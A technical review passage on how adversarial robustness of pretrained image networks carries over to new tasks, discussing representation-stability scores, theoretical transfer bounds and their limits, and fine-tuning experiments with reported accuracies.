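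Scores are harder to compare across networks because they depend on the scale of the representation. Doubling every entry of g(x) and halving the head's weights leaves the model's output unchanged but doubles the score. The ImageNet network had a higher score on Intel Image than the CIFAR-100 network had on Fashion-MNIST (2.75 versus 2.11) but a much smaller loss increase (0.14 versus 0.80). The two networks were also tested at different perturbation radii.

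The regression experiment compared three versions of one architecture under the same maximum-norm attack. The score was 2.3 for the adversarially trained version, 23.8 for the ordinarily trained one and 29.3 for an untrained one. The adversarially trained network, which had the lowest score, also had by far the smallest normalised loss increase on all four tasks. The score did not reliably rank the other two, since the untrained network had the smaller increase on two of the tasks.

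The score can also stay almost the same when robustness changes a lot. When CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, the ImageNet network's score was 15.7 and accuracy under attack was 16%. At 128 × 128, the score was 12.7 and accuracy under attack was 57%.

### A bound from contrastive learning

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, measure the movement of the representation by its angle. Their adversarial contrastive loss, L_con, is low when an image's representation points in nearly the same direction before and after an attack, and in a different direction from those of M comparison images. If the loss on the new task changes at most K times as fast as the representation, their theorem states that

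average loss increase ≤ K · √(2 − 2τ(ln(M + 1) − L_con))

where τ is a constant in the definition of L_con.

The formula needs further conditions. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the loss increase is at most K · √(2 − 2c). If an attack can also change the length of the representation, similarity doesn't limit the distance. L_con also contains the logarithm of a sum over the comparison images, which the formula replaces with M + 1. This replacement is safe only if the sum is at least M + 1. When every comparison image has similarity 0 to the original, the sum is only M.

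Even with these conditions, a useful bound requires a very stable representation. For a head whose largest row length is 4.4, K can be as high as 8.8. The bound then falls below ln 2 only if the similarity is above 0.997.

Liu and colleagues use the result to motivate an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They train it to keep its compressed representation stable under attack, then feed the reconstructed images to an unchanged pretrained model. K has to cover the reconstruction, the whole pretrained model and the head, so it may be very large. They also prove that accurate reconstruction under attack does not guarantee robustness, because a fragile classifier can fail on the small errors that remain.

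### When the data change

The AS score has to be measured on the new data. Learning theorists have instead tried to bound the worst-case loss on a target dataset from the worst-case loss on a source dataset and some distance between the two. Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, define such a distance by comparing pairs of models. For models h and h′, they take the largest disagreement between their predictions at any shared input in the ball and average it over a dataset. The adversarial discrepancy is the largest difference between the source average and the target average for any pair of models in the class. Their bound is

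target worst-case loss ≤ source worst-case loss + adversarial discrepancy + λ + complexity and sampling terms

where both losses are averages, and λ depends on how well the best models for the two datasets agree and how well they do on the source.

Because the discrepancy is taken over every pair of models, it can be large even when the model in use is robust on both datasets. Suppose every source input is 0, every target input is 1, ε is 0.1, and each model predicts "yes" above some threshold. Models with thresholds 0.8 and 1.2 agree throughout the source ball but disagree throughout the target ball. The discrepancy is therefore 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound is vacuous for every model in the class.

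The bound also requires a disagreement measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The squared error that Deng and colleagues analyse for regression does not satisfy it. For predictions of 0, 1 and 2, the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to 2.

Deng and colleagues conclude that robustness is at least as hard to transfer as accuracy, because the complexity term is never smaller for worst-case losses. Their proof establishes this for linear models whose weights have a bounded p-norm, with p between 1 and 2. For p above 2, the term they add to the lower bound is negative, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Even a larger complexity term would only weaken the guarantee, and wouldn't show that a trained model does worse.

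Their experiments with five sets of digit images gave mixed results. An adversarially trained network had 98.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST, where it was trained, and 38.8% on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Without attacks, its accuracy fell less, from 99.0% to 59.7%. But a network trained on photographed house numbers did better under attack on MNIST than on its own data, 46.6% compared with 42.6%, although its accuracy without attacks fell by 20 points. The change in accuracy was worse under attack than without attacks in 13 of the 20 pairs of datasets.

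### Do robust models transfer better?

*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) proves that, for linear representations, adversarial pretraining can also improve ordinary accuracy on a new task. The pretraining helps because it makes the model learn mainly from source tasks whose classes are easy to separate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that regularisation, meaning any restriction on the functions a network can learn, is a more basic cause of good transfer than robustness. In their example, all the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. If every input has x₂ = 0, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 1000x₂ are equally accurate on any source or target task. But changing x₂ by 0.01 leaves the first unchanged and moves the second by 10, so robustness doesn't affect transfer here.

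They bound how much the target loss, after training the best new head, exceeds the source loss. The bound is the largest absolute difference between the two losses over all representations in the class, with the best head for each task. Restricting the class can lower the bound but never raise it. Under mild conditions on the loss and on training, for every source task some target task attains the bound. The bound is therefore tight for the class of target tasks, but it may be loose for the one a developer cares about.

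Xu and colleagues varied the size of the last layer's weights while pretraining an 18-layer network, and found a correlation of about −0.9 between robustness and transfer. They measure transfer as target accuracy minus source accuracy, relative to an ordinary model, so it also rises when source accuracy falls and target accuracy stays the same. However, they report cases in which simple regularisation gave higher target accuracy than ordinary or adversarial training.

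### Adding a correction to a pretrained model

In *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, Wang and Arora (2024) keep one or more pretrained models fixed and add a simple learned function to a weighted sum of their outputs. Their bounds depend on L_aux, the weighted sum's average worst-case loss on the target data before the added function is learned. Unlike the discrepancy, L_aux is defined for the models in use.

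If L_aux is close to zero, the robust generalisation gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Otherwise it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. At 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.0001 and 0.01. The 1/n rate lasts until n is roughly 1/L_aux, or about 100 examples when L_aux = 0.01. It lasts longest when the pretrained models are already robust on the new task.

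These results assume that the learner finds the function with the lowest regularised worst-case loss, which is often too hard to compute. Wang and Arora also prove a bound for a practical algorithm that takes gradient steps on attacked examples. This bound has an extra term that is proportional to the perturbation radius and doesn't shrink with more data. They leave removing the term to future work.

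### Fine-tuning the whole network

When developers also update the pretrained layers, the representation changes, so an AS score measured beforehand no longer describes the final model. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with fine-tuning all the weights on ordinary images. With their CIFAR-100 network, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 42.2% after linear probing and 3.9% after full fine-tuning. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) also found that linear probing preserves robustness best, and suggests this is because it leaves robust features undistorted. But with Nern and colleagues' ImageNet network, which had a high AS score on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 15.8% after linear probing and 38.4% after full fine-tuning. A high score may therefore indicate that the representation needs to change.

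A public representation also helps attackers, who don't need to know anything about the head to look for perturbations that move the representation far. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers such attacks, which transfer to any model built on the same encoder. It aims to tune the encoder once so that it stays robust across tasks without further adversarial training.

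Most public networks are not robust, so there is little robustness to preserve. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six such networks on attacked images from five datasets. Training at the full attack radius from the start often kept a network from learning the new task for many epochs (passes through the data). Starting at radius 0 and raising it gradually avoided this. The table gives accuracy with no attack and with attacks of radius 4/255.

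| Pretrained network | New task | Full radius throughout | Gradually increasing radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, trained with CLIP | Car models | 2.8% / 1.6% | 90.9% / 74.1% |
| ViT | Aircraft models | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% |
| Swin | Varied objects | 80.0% / 57.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Dog breeds | 57.1% / 19.8% | 69.1% / 15.9% |

The gradual schedule raised ordinary accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, but it lowered accuracy under attack in nine of them.

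Whether robust pretraining is worthwhile depends on how much compute is available for fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 1,440 combinations of pretrained network, dataset, loss and fine-tuning method. Robustly pretrained networks did best when developers trained only the head or fine-tuned for five epochs. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, networks pretrained on ordinary labelled images did best. Faster attacks can allow more fine-tuning with the same compute. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning with one-step attacks took a quarter of the time needed with PGD and lowered robustness by an average of only 0.39% at a radius of 4 brightness levels and 1.39% at 8. One-step attacks were also much more stable in fine-tuning than in training from scratch.

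In one simple setting, robustness can provably carry over to new tasks without further training. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies transformers with simplified, linear attention, which learn each new classification task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. After adversarial pretraining on many tasks with normally distributed classes, they reach the optimal robust error on unseen tasks of the same family. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. For fine-tuned models in general, however, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) describes ensuring robustness as an open challenge.
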